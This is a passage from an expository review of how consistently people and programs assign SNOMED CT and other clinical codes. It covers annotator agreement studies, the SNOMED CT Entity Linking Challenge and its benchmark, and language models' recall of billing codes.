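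In *Variation of SNOMED CT Coding of Clinical Research Concepts Among Coding Experts*, Andrews, Richesson and Krischer (2007) asked three commercial coding companies to code 319 question and answer pairs from the forms of 15 rare-disease studies. The companies could combine several SNOMED CT concepts to express one question, a practice called post-coordination, so they could differ in how they built a code as well as in which concepts they chose. The researchers found no significant agreement among the companies, even with a very liberal definition of a match.

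### Six languages and two sets of vocabularies

These experiments don't show whether SNOMED CT is worse than other vocabularies. Researchers made that comparison in ASSESS CT, a project the European Union funded to help decide whether SNOMED CT should be Europe's core clinical vocabulary. *Quantitative analysis of manual annotation of clinical text samples* (Miñarro-Giménez, Cornet and colleagues, 2019) describes the experiment. The researchers took 60 fragments of clinical text, ten from each of six languages, and had translators put every fragment into the other five.

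Annotators divided the fragments into phrases and coded each phrase twice, once with SNOMED CT and once with a selection of other UMLS vocabularies. SNOMED CT had no German or Finnish translation, so annotators in those languages used only the other vocabularies. In each language, the researchers measured agreement on 20 fragments that every annotator coded (three annotators for French, two for the others).

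The table gives three results. Concept coverage is how much of the clinical content the codes fully expressed. Term coverage is the share of the words in the text that matched the vocabulary's terms. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works with any number of annotators. The researchers gave partial credit when two annotators' sets of codes overlapped.

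| Language | Concept coverage, SNOMED CT | Concept coverage, alternatives | Term coverage, SNOMED CT | Term coverage, alternatives | Alpha, SNOMED CT | Alpha, alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86% | 88% | 68% | 73% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Swedish | 87% | 59% | 47% | 35% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Dutch | 43% | 60% | 35% | 44% | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| French | 45% | 64% | 39% | 57% | 0.40 | 0.57 |
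| German | no translation | 82% | no translation | 72% | no translation | 0.73 |
| Finnish | no translation | 36% | no translation | 23% | no translation | 0.47 |

All the alphas are below 0.8, the usual threshold for good agreement. They would be even lower if annotators also had to agree on how well a code fitted the phrase. By that measure, alpha for English was 0.37 with SNOMED CT and 0.36 with the alternatives.

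Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues conclude that the vocabularies did not differ significantly. Their agreement figures do not fully support this, because alpha was clearly higher with the alternatives in Swedish, Dutch and French, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. But the Dutch and French versions of SNOMED CT were incomplete, and the Swedish version had only one term per concept, which makes concepts harder to find. English is the fairest comparison, and there agreement was the same for both, although the alternatives contained seven times as many concepts. Low agreement is therefore not unique to SNOMED CT, and a larger vocabulary does not always reduce agreement.

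The Swedish results also show that a vocabulary can contain the right concept without the words doctors use for it. Swedish SNOMED CT covered as much of the content as the English version, but far fewer of the words. A program that searched only for the official Swedish terms would miss many findings that have a code.

### What the annotators disagreed about

A follow-up, *Qualitative analysis of manual annotations of clinical text with SNOMED CT* (Miñarro-Giménez, Martínez-Costa and colleagues, 2018), examined the 20 English fragments phrase by phrase. The two annotators were physicians or final-year medical students. Two coding experts reviewed the annotators' codes and then wrote a reference standard for 231 phrases.

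Both annotators matched the reference exactly on 50 of the 231 phrases (21.6%). On another 17, they agreed with each other, but the experts preferred different codes, so the annotators gave identical codes for 67 phrases (29%). That rate is much lower than the alpha of 0.64 because it gives no partial credit for inexact matches. The researchers cite a similar figure of 33% for the three coding companies.

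They then sorted the departures from the reference by cause. One phrase could have several causes.

| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human issues | 156 | an annotator coded "MVT", a combination of three cancer drugs, as a multivitamin |
| Gaps in the annotation guideline | 38 | no rule on whether "blood pressure" is a finding or something to be observed |
| Structure of SNOMED CT | 22 | "malignant lymphoma" exists both as a disorder and as a tissue abnormality |
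| Similar names for different concepts | 22 | "Worried" has the synonym "Anxious cognitions", which resembles "Anxiety" |
| Ambiguous language in the text | 9 | "artery" stands for the internal iliac artery named earlier |

By this count, human error was the main cause, mostly carelessness such as typing mistakes. However, the annotators did not take part in the analysis, so the researchers had to guess why they chose each code. Some of these errors depended on the vocabulary and the search tool. An annotator who typed "intractable pain" into the project's browser would not find "Chronic intractable pain" without adding a wildcard character.

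The structure of SNOMED CT and its similar names account for 44 of the 247 cases. Many of the 38 guideline cases also arose because SNOMED CT offered two suitable concepts and the guideline did not specify which to use. Near-equivalent codes therefore probably caused between a fifth and a third of these disagreements. Better-trained coders could avoid many of the other errors, but training alone would not teach them which of two suitable codes to use.

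### Two defensible codes for one finding

SNOMED CT contains near-equivalent codes, so two coders can choose differently without either making a mistake. In *Mapping the categories of the Swedish primary health care version of ICD-10* (Vikström, Skånér and colleagues, 2007), two people independently matched each category to one SNOMED CT concept. For "hallux valgus", in which the big toe bends towards the others, one coder chose "Hallux valgus" and the other chose "Acquired hallux valgus". The first matches the words exactly. The second is more specific, but it is also reasonable because ICD-10 lists the condition among acquired deformities.

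Suppose two hospitals each treat 100 patients with this condition, but their coders habitually use different codes for it. A search for "Acquired hallux valgus" would find 100 patients at one hospital and none at the other, and a researcher could conclude that the condition was absent from the second hospital. Different coding habits may also partly explain why the two Utah health organizations that Kiser and colleagues studied shared so few codes.

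Some near-equivalents would cause more serious search errors. For "former smoker", one of the ASSESS CT annotators chose "Ex-smoker" and the other combined "Smoker" with "In the past". If a hospital coded former smokers the second way, a search for "Smoker" would count them as current smokers unless it also checked the qualifier.

The UMLS gives some terms separate identifiers even though they have the same clinical meaning. Varghese, Sandmann and Dugas (2018), in *Web-Based Information Infrastructure Increases the Interrater Reliability of Medical Coders*, give the example of "antidementia drug" and "antidementia agents". A program that treats every code as a distinct meaning will count them as two findings.

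Record software can also make codes inconsistent, even when coders agree. Palestine, Merrill and colleagues (2018) compared the ICD-10 codes that two record systems generated for 27 forms of uveitis, an inflammation inside the eye. The systems coded 13 of the 27 differently, according to Ophthalmology 360's *Two EHR Systems Show Variability in Coding for Uveitic Diseases*. Two clinics using different systems could therefore enter the same diagnosis and record different codes.

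Sometimes clinicians differ in whether they enter a code at all. *Clinical coding of long COVID in English primary care*, a study of 58 million patients' records, found that 26.7% of general practices had never used any of the long COVID codes by late April 2021. Practices that used one brand of record software, EMIS, recorded the condition far more often than those that used another, TPP. Differences in patients' health are unlikely to explain a gap that large. A later study, *Clinical coding of long COVID in primary care 2020–2023*, combined 15 SNOMED CT codes for diagnoses and referrals to find patients with the condition. Combining codes helps when clinicians choose different ones, but it still misses patients whose clinicians entered none.

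### Merging neighbouring codes

SNOMED CT's hierarchy partly solves this problem. If "Acquired hallux valgus" sits below "Hallux valgus", a search for the broader concept and everything under it finds the patients at both hospitals. The agreement scores from ASSESS CT don't reflect this, because they count two neighbouring concepts as a full mismatch.

Del-Pinto, Demetriou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding*, measured how close two coders' choices are when they differ. Two practising rheumatologists coded the same 291 lines from the diagnosis lists in rheumatology outpatient letters at a hospital in Salford, England. The researchers counted the steps between the rheumatologists' codes in the SNOMED CT hierarchy, averaging when a line had several codes.

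| Lines | Identical codes | Within 1 step | Within 2 steps | Within 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |
| One finding | 82% | 91% | 96% | 98% |
| Several findings | 8% | 17% | 42% | 75% |

Treating codes one step apart as equal would remove about 30% of the disagreement, and allowing two steps would remove about 63%. Agreement was already higher than in the older studies, probably because the doctors were coding short diagnosis lines in their own field and the researchers ignored qualifiers such as "left" or "previous".

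Merging codes by distance also discards differences that matter. One coder recorded "mild colitis" as "Disorder of colon", one step from the correct "Colitis", and a panel of clinicians rejected this code as too broad. Of the few sets of codes that the panel judged unacceptable, 53% were within two steps of the right answer, while about a third of those it judged merely acceptable were more than three steps away. Distance is therefore a useful rough guide for counting all patients with arthritis, but a poor one for finding those with a particular subtype.

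Some codes with nearly the same meaning are in different branches of SNOMED CT. For example, "malignant lymphoma" exists as both a disorder and a tissue abnormality, and moving up a step or two from each code does not lead to a shared concept. Software could in principle use the formal definitions of SNOMED CT concepts to work out that two codes mean the same thing. Andrews, Patrick and colleagues (2008), in *Comparing Heterogeneous SNOMED CT Coding of Clinical Research Concepts*, tried this on the three companies' codes and still did not get acceptably comparable data. In the ASSESS CT follow-up, Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues found no disagreement that logical reasoning could resolve.

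The main obstacle to computing whether two expressions are equivalent is that many concepts lack a complete formal definition. In 2006 this was true of about 85% of active concepts, according to a figure Vikström and colleagues obtained from the vocabulary's publisher. For example, "Ex-smoker" has no formal link to "in the past", so a program cannot derive one expression from the other. Computing equivalence has so far removed almost none of the disagreement in these experiments.

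Researchers can instead decide by hand which codes to group, but they disagree about that too. For *CUICurate*, two annotators judged about 1,700 to 2,100 candidate UMLS concepts for each of five conditions. Kappa for whether a concept belonged in the group was 0.87 for ischaemic stroke but 0.35 for chronic heart failure, where one annotator included 161 concepts and the other 410. The overlap was smaller when people collected concepts independently by searching the UMLS browser. Two sets for "poor mobility" contained 148 different concepts in total, and only 12 were in both. Grouping works well for conditions with clear boundaries, but two research teams studying a vaguer condition may define different patient groups from identical codes.

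### Rules, suggestions and shorter lists

Explicit rules prevent some disagreements between coders. In the Swedish trial, a primary care physician and a health informatician worked through 972 categories in three random batches and set new rules after each of the first two. One rule excluded concepts that SNOMED CT marks as having limited clinical value, although these often matched the ICD-10 wording exactly. The coders' agreement rose from 69% in the first batch to 83% in the last.

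Some of the improvement may have come from practice and not from the rules. The improvement between the second and third batches was not statistically significant, which suggests that further rules would have helped less. The task was also easier than coding notes, since the coders worked from a list of category titles. Even so, they agreed on only 23% of the categories in the ICD-10 chapter on factors influencing health status and contact with health services, where many categories describe situations, not diseases. A rate of 83% on this task is probably close to the best that rules alone can achieve on clinical notes.

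Another approach is to suggest codes that others have already used. Varghese and colleagues recruited six final-year medical students, whom they call medical experts. None had experience of UMLS coding. Three coded free-text entry criteria for clinical trials and three coded structured quality-assurance forms, 602 items in all. Halfway through, each student received an hour's training and access to a tool that suggested codes from a collection of more than 300,000 coded items.

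| Items | Alpha before | Alpha after |
|---|---|---|
| Free-text criteria, all | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Free-text criteria, one code each | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Free-text criteria, several codes | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Structured forms, all | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Structured forms, one code each | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Structured forms, several codes | 0.12 | 0.15 |

The training and the tool together removed between a quarter and a third of the disagreement beyond chance. Most of the gain on free text came from the students using a single code more often. All three used a single code for 20 of 142 criteria before the training and for 67 of 150 afterwards. They hardly became more consistent when they used several codes. With each additional code, another coder is less likely to choose the same set.

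The experiment had no control group, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Varghese and colleagues also did not check whether the codes were correct. If a tool suggests the same unsuitable code to everyone, agreement will rise, but everyone's data will contain the same error.

A Canadian team had more experienced coders and cleaner material. In *Developing a SNOMED CT–Based Value Set to Document Symptoms and Diagnoses*, Lau, Bird and colleagues (2025) asked two research pharmacists to assign SNOMED CT codes to 827 standardized terms for the effects of harmful drug reactions. An existing map supplied codes for 522 of the terms, and both pharmacists accepted every one. Their overall kappa was 0.87, but they differed on 139 terms. All of those must be among the 305 terms for which they had to search for a code, which makes the rate of disagreement on those terms 46%. Some of these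 differences were probably about how well a code fitted, since kappa would be lower than 0.87 if the pharmacists had chosen different codes for all 139 terms. A good map that someone has already checked can remove nearly all disagreement on the terms it covers.

The most effective way to improve agreement is to give coders fewer choices. In *Developing and testing a framework for coding general practitioners’ free-text diagnoses*, raters chose from 105 diagnostic codes based on ICD-10, and kappa was at least 0.81 for 69 of them, reaching 0.97 for primary hypertension. In *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries*, two annotators labeled the same text and reached an F1 against each other of 0.72 with detailed labels and 0.82 with broad ones, so grouping the labels removed about a third of the disagreement. However, a hospital that stores only the broad labels has to go back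 to the notes to recover the detail.

Developers who need that detail have to accept less consistent labels, which lower the score any program can reach. In a study by Del-Pinto and colleagues, commercial coding software matched the codes clinicians had agreed on for 62% of lines, and two rheumatologists matched them for 78% on average. The panel nevertheless rated 88% of the software's codes and 98% of the doctors' as good or acceptable, so exact matching counted many usable codes as errors for both. Results from the SNOMED CT Entity Linking Challenge need the same caution, because its annotators also disagreed with one another.

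## The SNOMED CT Entity Linking Challenge

Most experiments on coding consistency used short texts, such as lines from a diagnosis list. Between December 2023 and March 2024, SNOMED International, which publishes SNOMED CT, sponsored a competition that used complete hospital notes. DrivenData, which runs data science competitions, hosted it. Entrants had to write a program that finds the clinical phrases in a discharge summary and links each one to a SNOMED CT concept. Davidson, Hardman and colleagues (2025) count 553 registered entrants in their paper on the results, *SNOMED CT entity linking challenge*.

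The organisers drew 272 discharge summaries at random from MIMIC. Their annotators marked 74,808 phrases and linked them to 6,624 concepts. Entrants could train their programs on 204 of the summaries, and the organisers kept the other 68 hidden for the final test.

### The annotators' rules

Six annotators with clinical backgrounds worked on the notes for four weeks. They could use only three branches of SNOMED CT, which contain about 117,000 clinical findings, 59,000 procedures and 41,000 body structures. The competition therefore left out medicines.

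Three rules kept the task manageable. Annotators gave each phrase the single closest concept they could find and did not combine concepts to express a more exact meaning. If SNOMED CT had one concept for a compound phrase, they had to use it instead of coding the parts separately. They did not record whether a finding was present, absent or in the past. Songsiritat (2026) notes in *SNO-PI* that denied symptoms and family history received the same codes as the patient's own findings. A program with a perfect score would therefore still list relatives' diseases as the patient's.

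The annotation rules left some choices open. SNOMED CT has a concept for "Swollen abdomen" and another, "Normal abdominal contour", for its absence, so an annotator reading that the abdomen was not swollen could reasonably choose either. Annotators also could not mark overlapping phrases, so in "Family History of cancer—lung and liver", the code for liver cancer had to go on "liver" alone, and it was unclear whether the code for lung cancer belonged on "lung" or on "cancer—lung".

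Annotation teams usually practise until they label consistently before starting on the real data, but this team kept revising how it labelled throughout because it found new concepts and unclear cases in every note. Each week all six people labelled one shared note and discussed the differences. Near the end, they relabelled notes that contained disputed concepts, and a third person's vote settled any remaining disagreement. According to Hardman and colleagues, two people made about 70% of the annotations.

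### Scoring by characters

The competition used intersection over union (IoU). For each concept, this is the number of characters that both the program and the annotators linked to the concept, divided by the number that either of them linked to it:

IoU = characters marked by both / characters marked by either

Davidson and colleagues illustrate the scoring with the sentence "CT head revealed no internal hemorrhage." The annotators linked "CT head", which has seven characters including the space, to the concept for a CT scan of the head. A program that links only "CT" scores 2/7, or 0.286. The paper gives 2/16, or 0.125, for a program that links "CT head revealed". This looks like a mistake, because all seven characters of "CT head" are among the 16 in the longer phrase, so the score should be 7/16, or about 0.44.

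The final score is the average over all concepts that occur in either the annotators' labels or the program's output, so a concept that occurs once counts as much as one that occurs 200 times. A wrong code lowers the score more than a missed phrase does. If the notes mention two findings once each, a program that codes one correctly and misses the other scores 1 and 0, an average of 0.5. If it gives the second finding a neighbouring code instead, that code adds another 0 and the average falls to 0.33. The scoring ignores SNOMED CT's hierarchy, so a close neighbour scores no better than an unrelated disease, although a hospital looking for patients for a registry would usually prefer the close neighbour.

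### A dictionary, an encoder and a generative model

The organisers published a simple baseline system that scored 0.179. Gibboni reports in *Meet the winners of the SNOMED CT Entity Linking Challenge* that 25 participants had beaten it by the end of the competition. The median final entry scored 0.257.

The winning team, KIRI, from an Israeli research institute, had planned to use a large language model. It built a dictionary only for comparison, found that the dictionary worked better with the available data, and developed that instead. Most entries match a section heading and a phrase to a code, so the same phrase can have different codes in different parts of a note. The team took entries from the training labels, SNOMED CT's own names and additional synonyms, then added variants by applying simple language rules and reordering words. When several entries match, the program favors longer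 phrases and entries specific to the current section.

The second team, SNOBERT, fine-tuned two BERT models, one to find phrases and one to link them to concepts. The third, MITEL-UNIUD from the University of Udine in Italy, fine-tuned generative language models for both steps. To link each phrase, it retrieved a list of plausible concepts and had the model choose one.

| Team | Method | Official score | Score weighted by frequency | Concepts in the training notes | Concepts absent from the training notes |
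|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KIRI | dictionary | 0.420 | 0.619 | 0.526 | 0.270 |
| SNOBERT | BERT encoders | 0.419 | 0.615 | 0.521 | 0.235 |
| MITEL-UNIUD | generative models | 0.378 | 0.572 | 0.470 | 0.231 |

KIRI and SNOBERT were effectively tied, with almost identical confidence intervals under resampling. All three programs did better when the score gave more weight to common concepts, so they did worse on rare ones. They also tended to fail on the same concepts. When Davidson and colleagues let the three programs vote, the score rose only to 0.442. They concluded that the data limited performance more than the choice of method did, and that none of the programs was ready for use in clinical decisions. However, all three scored above 0.95 on a quarter of the concepts.

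### Concepts with few or no examples

The test notes contained 1,288 concepts that never occur in the training notes. These were 32% of the concepts in the test but only 8.4% of the annotations, so missing them lowered the official score far more than it would lower a count of correctly coded phrases. Hardman and colleagues restricted the published baseline to the 5,336 concepts in the training notes, so it could not code any of the new ones and could not have scored above 0.68 even with no other errors.

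The dictionary scored highest of the three programs on the unseen concepts, probably because it contained SNOMED CT's names and synonyms for them. This suggests that a vocabulary is most useful where a system has no labelled examples, as with a disease that the developers' hospital rarely treated. The dictionary's advantage was small, though, and it still scored only about half as well on these concepts as on the rest. Unseen concepts also explain only part of its low official score, which would have risen by about 0.08 if it had done as well on them as on the others.

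Many of the remaining errors involved concepts that the programs had seen only a few times. Of the 5,336 concepts in the training notes, 2,162 occur once, according to the second team's paper, *SNOBERT* (2024). Davidson and colleagues examined 1,260 concepts on which all three programs scored below 0.1. The programs missed phrases for these concepts about as often as they linked them to the wrong concept. Over 90% of the missed phrases came from 263 concepts, only four of which had more than five training examples. Concepts that occurred in many different notes were easier than concepts repeated within a few.

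These results measure performance on unfamiliar concepts but not at unfamiliar hospitals, because all 272 notes come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The training and test notes therefore share templates, headings and local abbreviations. The winning dictionary relied on headings, as the Utah influenza program did. At a hospital with different headings, the dictionary's general entries would still match, but it would lose much of its ability to use the section to choose between meanings.

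### Several codes for "stable"

Every program scored zero on the concept "Symptom not changed". The annotators used it 20 times, 15 of them for the word "stable" and the rest for phrases such as "no notable interval change". Davidson and colleagues collected every concept the annotators had linked to any of these phrases.

| Concept | Times used for these phrases | Average score of the three winners |
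|---|---|---|
| Patient's condition stable | 206 | 0.60 |
| Symptom not changed | 20 | 0.00 |
| Stable blood pressure | 6 | 0.39 |
| Normal vital signs | 5 | 0.91 |
| Patient condition unchanged | 1 | 0.09 |

The programs found 94% of the text coded as "Patient's condition stable" and none of the text coded as "Symptom not changed", evidently because they had learned to give "stable" its most common code. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that several of these concepts are interchangeable. If nothing in the notes determined which of the two the annotators chose, the programs could not have learned to distinguish them, and using the most common code was sensible.

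The programs handled "Normal vital signs" well because it occurs only in the highly structured results section of the notes. That clue would be missing from the notes of a hospital that lays them out differently.

The "stable" example is a variant of the problem with "Hallux valgus" and "Acquired hallux valgus". A label list with one entry for "stable" would prevent it, but that entry would cover both stable blood pressure and a stable patient.

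### Whether annotator agreement sets a ceiling

Davidson and colleagues estimated annotator agreement at 0.85 and described this as an upper bound on the score any program could reach. They measured agreement with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of annotations that two people share divided by the number that either of them made, and ignored differences in where a phrase starts and ends.

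For a single concept, this is the same as IoU without the penalty for misplaced boundaries. But the agreement figure pools all annotations, so common concepts dominate it, while the competition score weights every concept equally.

An agreement of 0.85 between annotators could correspond to a much lower ceiling on the official score, which averages over concepts. Suppose two annotators label the same 100 phrases. Ninety express one common concept, and the annotators agree on all of them. The other ten each express a different rare concept, and the annotators agree on five and choose different codes for the other five. They share 95 of 105 distinct annotations, for a Jaccard similarity of 0.90. If one annotator's labels were scored against the other's, the common concept and the five agreed rare ones would each score 1. The five disagreements would add ten concepts with a score of 0, for an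 average of 6/16, or 0.375. The 0.85 agreement is more comparable to the frequency-weighted score, on which the winner reached 0.619, although that score also penalizes misplaced boundaries.

A program could also exceed 0.85, because the agreement figure compares individual annotators with one another, while many of the final labels come from a vote. Voted labels should contain fewer individual mistakes, so a good program might match them more closely than two annotators match each other. The figure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound. Scoring each annotator's original labels against the final ones with the competition's formula would give a better estimate, but Davidson and colleagues do not report those scores.

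Later work on the same notes suggests that the real ceiling is well below 0.85. Songsiritat found that annotators had marked every occurrence of "pcp" (usually "primary care physician" in discharge notes) in 32 notes and none in 38 others. Knowing whether a phrase was marked elsewhere in the same note was enough to predict whether it was marked 83.5% of the time, compared with 70.9% for knowing the phrase alone. This probably reflects each annotator's habits, which a program cannot know from the text of a new note.

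Annotators may also have labelled the test notes more thoroughly than the training notes. The test notes have about 342 annotations each, compared with 253 in the training notes. If the organisers split the notes at random, chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Either the test notes are longer or the annotators marked more in them.

### Gaps in earlier datasets

The annotators had to choose the closest concept, so the competition data do not record where SNOMED CT lacks a suitable one. The ShARe corpus, an earlier set of hospital notes, does record this. Its annotators could not find a single code for about 30% of the disorders they marked, and Osborne and colleagues later recoded these 5,397 mentions.

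Much of that gap came from the annotation rules. The original team had excluded the UMLS category "finding", which it called a noisy catch-all that people could not label consistently. Osborne and colleagues allowed all of SNOMED CT and several concepts per phrase, and their labellers found codes for all but eight mentions. For 83% of the mentions, they needed only one code besides details such as the body site, which the earlier labellers had often already recorded. They found no suitable combination of codes for three phrases, including "echogenic kidney".

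The labels had fuller coverage but low consistency. Two labellers chose exactly the same codes for 52.4% of the mentions. In one disagreement, one labeller coded "redness" as "Erythema" and the other as "Redness". Agreement was 78.2% with partial credit for codes that share ancestors in the hierarchy. Findings, which include "stable", were the largest category in the SNOMED CT competition.

The 2019 n2c2 competition used 13,609 phrases and 3,792 different codes from SNOMED CT and RxNorm. The system presented in *Clinical Term Normalization Using Learned Edit Patterns and Subconcept Matching* chose the right code for 80.79% of the test phrases. Entrants only had to code phrases that people had already marked, and this figure counts every phrase equally, so it is a poor guide to how the same system would have done in the later SNOMED CT Entity Linking Challenge.

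Small datasets also contain less ambiguity than clinical language does. *Ambiguity in medical concept normalization* (Newman-Griffis et al., 2021) reports that fewer than 15% of the phrases in such datasets had more than one meaning within the dataset, while over half had more than one in the UMLS. Any two datasets shared between 2% and 36% of their phrases, and annotators had given 40% of the shared phrases different sets of concepts. A program that learns a phrase's meaning from one dataset will therefore often be wrong on another.

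### Corrected labels and a new benchmark

In February 2026, the organisers released a corrected version of the competition data. Their review affected about 4.5% of the annotations. They moved some boundaries, removed some labels, changed some concepts and added phrases the annotators had missed. They also checked that every concept was still active in the November 2025 international edition of SNOMED CT.

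The data remained sparse after the corrections. Noori (2026), in *SNOMED CT Concept Recommendation from Masked Clinical Context*, counted 75,491 annotations in the new version and found that 1,278 of the 4,068 concepts in the old test notes still did not occur in the training notes. Noori also tested how well the surrounding text identifies a concept by deleting the phrase itself and using simple word-counting methods to guess the concept from 350 characters on either side. For concepts that occur in the training notes, the best method ranked the right one first in 14.8% of cases and among the top ten in 33.4%. For concepts found in only one or two training notes, the top-ten figure was 7.7%. Language models would presumably use the context better, but the drop shows how little a program can learn from one or two examples.

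On 1 March 2026, the organisers opened a permanent benchmark with 20 new hidden notes containing about 5,000 annotations. In its announcement, *SNOMED CT Entity Linking AI Benchmark*, SNOMED International describes the data as newly updated and annotated MIMIC notes, so this test, too, apparently covers only the Boston hospital. Entrants can train on all 272 public notes and submit their code to DrivenData, which runs it on the hidden ones. Songsiritat gives the leaderboard as of 18 October 2026.

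| System | Official score | Score weighted by frequency |
|---|---|---|
| SNO-PI (first place) | 0.539 | 0.663 |
| Second place | 0.499 | 0.642 |
| Third place | 0.470 | 0.627 |
| Organisers' dictionary, modelled on the 2024 winner | 0.458 | 0.623 |
| Organisers' search system with the Qwen3 language model | 0.232 | 0.216 |

The dictionary approach scored 0.420 in 2024 and 0.458 on the new benchmark. Additional training notes, corrected labels and different test notes could all have contributed to that increase. The leader scored 0.08 higher than the dictionary with the same public labels, so that gap comes from a better method. The data therefore limited the 2024 entries less than Davidson and colleagues concluded.

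### What the leading system learns from the vocabulary

Songsiritat, a physician at the University of Queensland, built SNO-PI, a program that works in stages. It first proposes many phrases, using exact matches with SNOMED CT terms, a BERT tagger and all phrases marked in the training notes. For each phrase, it retrieves ten candidate concepts with a model trained on UMLS synonyms. Three BERT-type encoders and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model then score the candidates and the option of linking the phrase to nothing.

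Songsiritat first trained the encoders on SNOMED CT itself, to match a synonym to the right concept among similar ones. After this, one encoder ranked the right concept first for 85% of the phrases whose concepts occur in the training notes and 71% of those whose concepts do not. Training on labelled notes then raised these figures to 95% and 83%.

Labelled notes made a much bigger difference to whether the system would link a phrase at all. With them, the share of phrases with unseen concepts that the encoder both ranked correctly and chose to link rose from 11% to 73%. Some of the increase is unsurprising, because the model had not previously practised deciding whether to link. Still, the result suggests that a program can learn much of what the concepts mean from a vocabulary, but needs labelled notes to learn which phrases the annotators would mark.

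Songsiritat also estimated that always choosing the right concept from the existing candidates would have added about 0.30 to the score, compared with 0.12 for perfect detection of phrases and 0.06 for perfect retrieval. Some of the wrong choices were near misses, such as "Renal calculus" where the annotators chose "Staghorn calculus", a type of kidney stone. Always resolving such cases as the annotators did would have added 0.085, but no rule that Songsiritat tried gained more than 0.0005, because the annotators had linked the same phrase sometimes to one concept and sometimes to a neighbouring one.

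SNO-PI's encoders also trained on 50,000 unlabelled MIMIC discharge summaries, which taught them the Boston hospital's abbreviations and layout. This is a reasonable way to adapt a system, and another hospital could do the same with its own notes. But because of this training, the leaderboard does not measure how SNO-PI would perform at a hospital whose notes were not in its training data.

### Language models on relabelled notes

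General language models have done much worse on these notes. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their companies had all released newer models by the time the paper appeared in November 2026. Opus had the best score, 0.146, when it could choose from five retrieved concepts for each phrase. The models did worse when they had to supply codes from memory. The 2024 winner's dictionary, retrained for the comparison, scored 0.505.

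The comparison favours the dictionary, which drew on 204 labelled notes. The language models had only general instructions, which did not show which phrases the annotators tended to mark. The instructions also asked for medications, which the labels do not cover. Unless the researchers discarded those answers before scoring, each drug would have counted as a zero in the average. Qwen3 did poorly in the organisers' search system but was the strongest single component of SNO-PI after fine-tuning on the labelled notes.

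Born and colleagues also used different labels. They work for Emtelligent, which sells a rival system. They relabelled the notes with the company's software because the original annotators had marked some phrases, such as "BLOOD Glucose", in some places but not others. They then used a smaller Claude model to remove suspected errors and merged the result with the original annotations. Emtelligent's software scored 0.781 against these labels, which it had largely produced, and Born and colleagues say this is not a fair comparison.

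Born and colleagues also calculated a score that gives partial credit when the program's concept is similar in meaning to the annotators'. Opus's score rose from 0.146 to 0.454 and the dictionary's from 0.505 to 0.639. Many of the language model's answers were therefore close to the labels without matching them exactly. The partial credit is probably too generous, because it is based on embeddings, which often give unrelated medical terms some similarity.

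### Editions of the vocabulary

SNOMED International regularly adds concepts to SNOMED CT and makes others inactive, so the list of codes depends on the edition. The 2024 competition used the May 2023 international edition. TT, a user of DrivenData's forum, later tried to run the published baseline code but could not find that edition and got an error with another one. TT was told to use the November 2025 edition.

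Songsiritat could not obtain the November 2025 edition and used an Australian one from August 2025, in which 100 of the concepts in the training notes are inactive. Born and colleagues chose the March 2025 American edition, which contains the international concepts and others added for use in the United States. These groups worked on notes from the same hospital but had different lists of valid codes.

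In the competition, a program scores zero on any concept missing from its edition of SNOMED CT, even if it interprets the phrase correctly. Hospitals that exchange coded findings can similarly lose records when a code is active in one hospital's edition but inactive in another's. They need to agree on an edition as well as a vocabulary, or keep a table that converts inactive codes to their replacements.

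## Language models that supply the codes themselves

In the tests by Born and colleagues, language models did worse when they had to supply SNOMED CT codes from memory than when they could choose from a list. A model can interpret a phrase correctly and still give the wrong code. It learns what "dyspnoea" means from the many sentences that contain the word, but the code 267036007 can't be worked out from the word, so the model can give it only if it has learned the exact pairing.

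Some codes are easier to guess than others. Dobbins (2025) points out in *Generalizable and scalable multistage biomedical concept normalization leveraging large language models* that the characters in C0011860, the UMLS identifier for type 2 diabetes, are essentially arbitrary, while ICD-10 codes for diabetes begin with E. A model that has learned this pattern can get the start of an ICD-10 code right without memorizing the whole code.

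Pairings of terms with their identifiers are also rare in published papers. In *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) studied the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a vocabulary of signs and symptoms that geneticists use to describe patients. They searched PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, for every term and identifier. The average term had 30,903 hits, compared with 1.1 for the average identifier.

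### Billing codes from memory in 2023

*Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues, 2024) reports an early, large test of recall that is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers collected the billing codes that appeared in a year of records at the Mount Sinai Health System in New York. The set contained 7,697 codes from ICD-9-CM (which American hospitals used until 2015), 15,950 from ICD-10-CM and 3,673 from CPT (which covers procedures). In December 2023, the researchers gave each model a code's official description and asked for the code.

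| Model | ICD-9-CM, exact match | ICD-10-CM, exact match | CPT, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 45.9% | 33.9% | 49.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28.9% | 18.2% | 31.9% |
| Gemini Pro | 10.7% | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 1.2% | 1.5% | 2.6% |

GPT-4 did much better on common codes. It got 75.5% right on 200 ICD-10-CM codes that the researchers sampled in proportion to how often the hospitals used them. This figure is a better guide to everyday billing, where a few codes account for most entries, while the lower figure is more relevant to rare diseases.

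When GPT-4 gave a wrong ICD-10-CM code, the longest run of correct characters was most often three. Soroush and colleagues attribute such errors partly to how language models split text into tokens, which divides a code at places unrelated to its structure. A model may therefore produce the characters for the right family of diseases but get the rest wrong.

Two physicians also judged how close the wrong codes were in meaning to the right ones. They agreed moderately (kappa between 0.46 and 0.60), so the size of an error is partly a matter of opinion. The task was artificial because it used official code descriptions, which clinical notes rarely contain. Mount Sinai warned in a press release that models could do worse in real use.

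### Recall in 2025 and 2026

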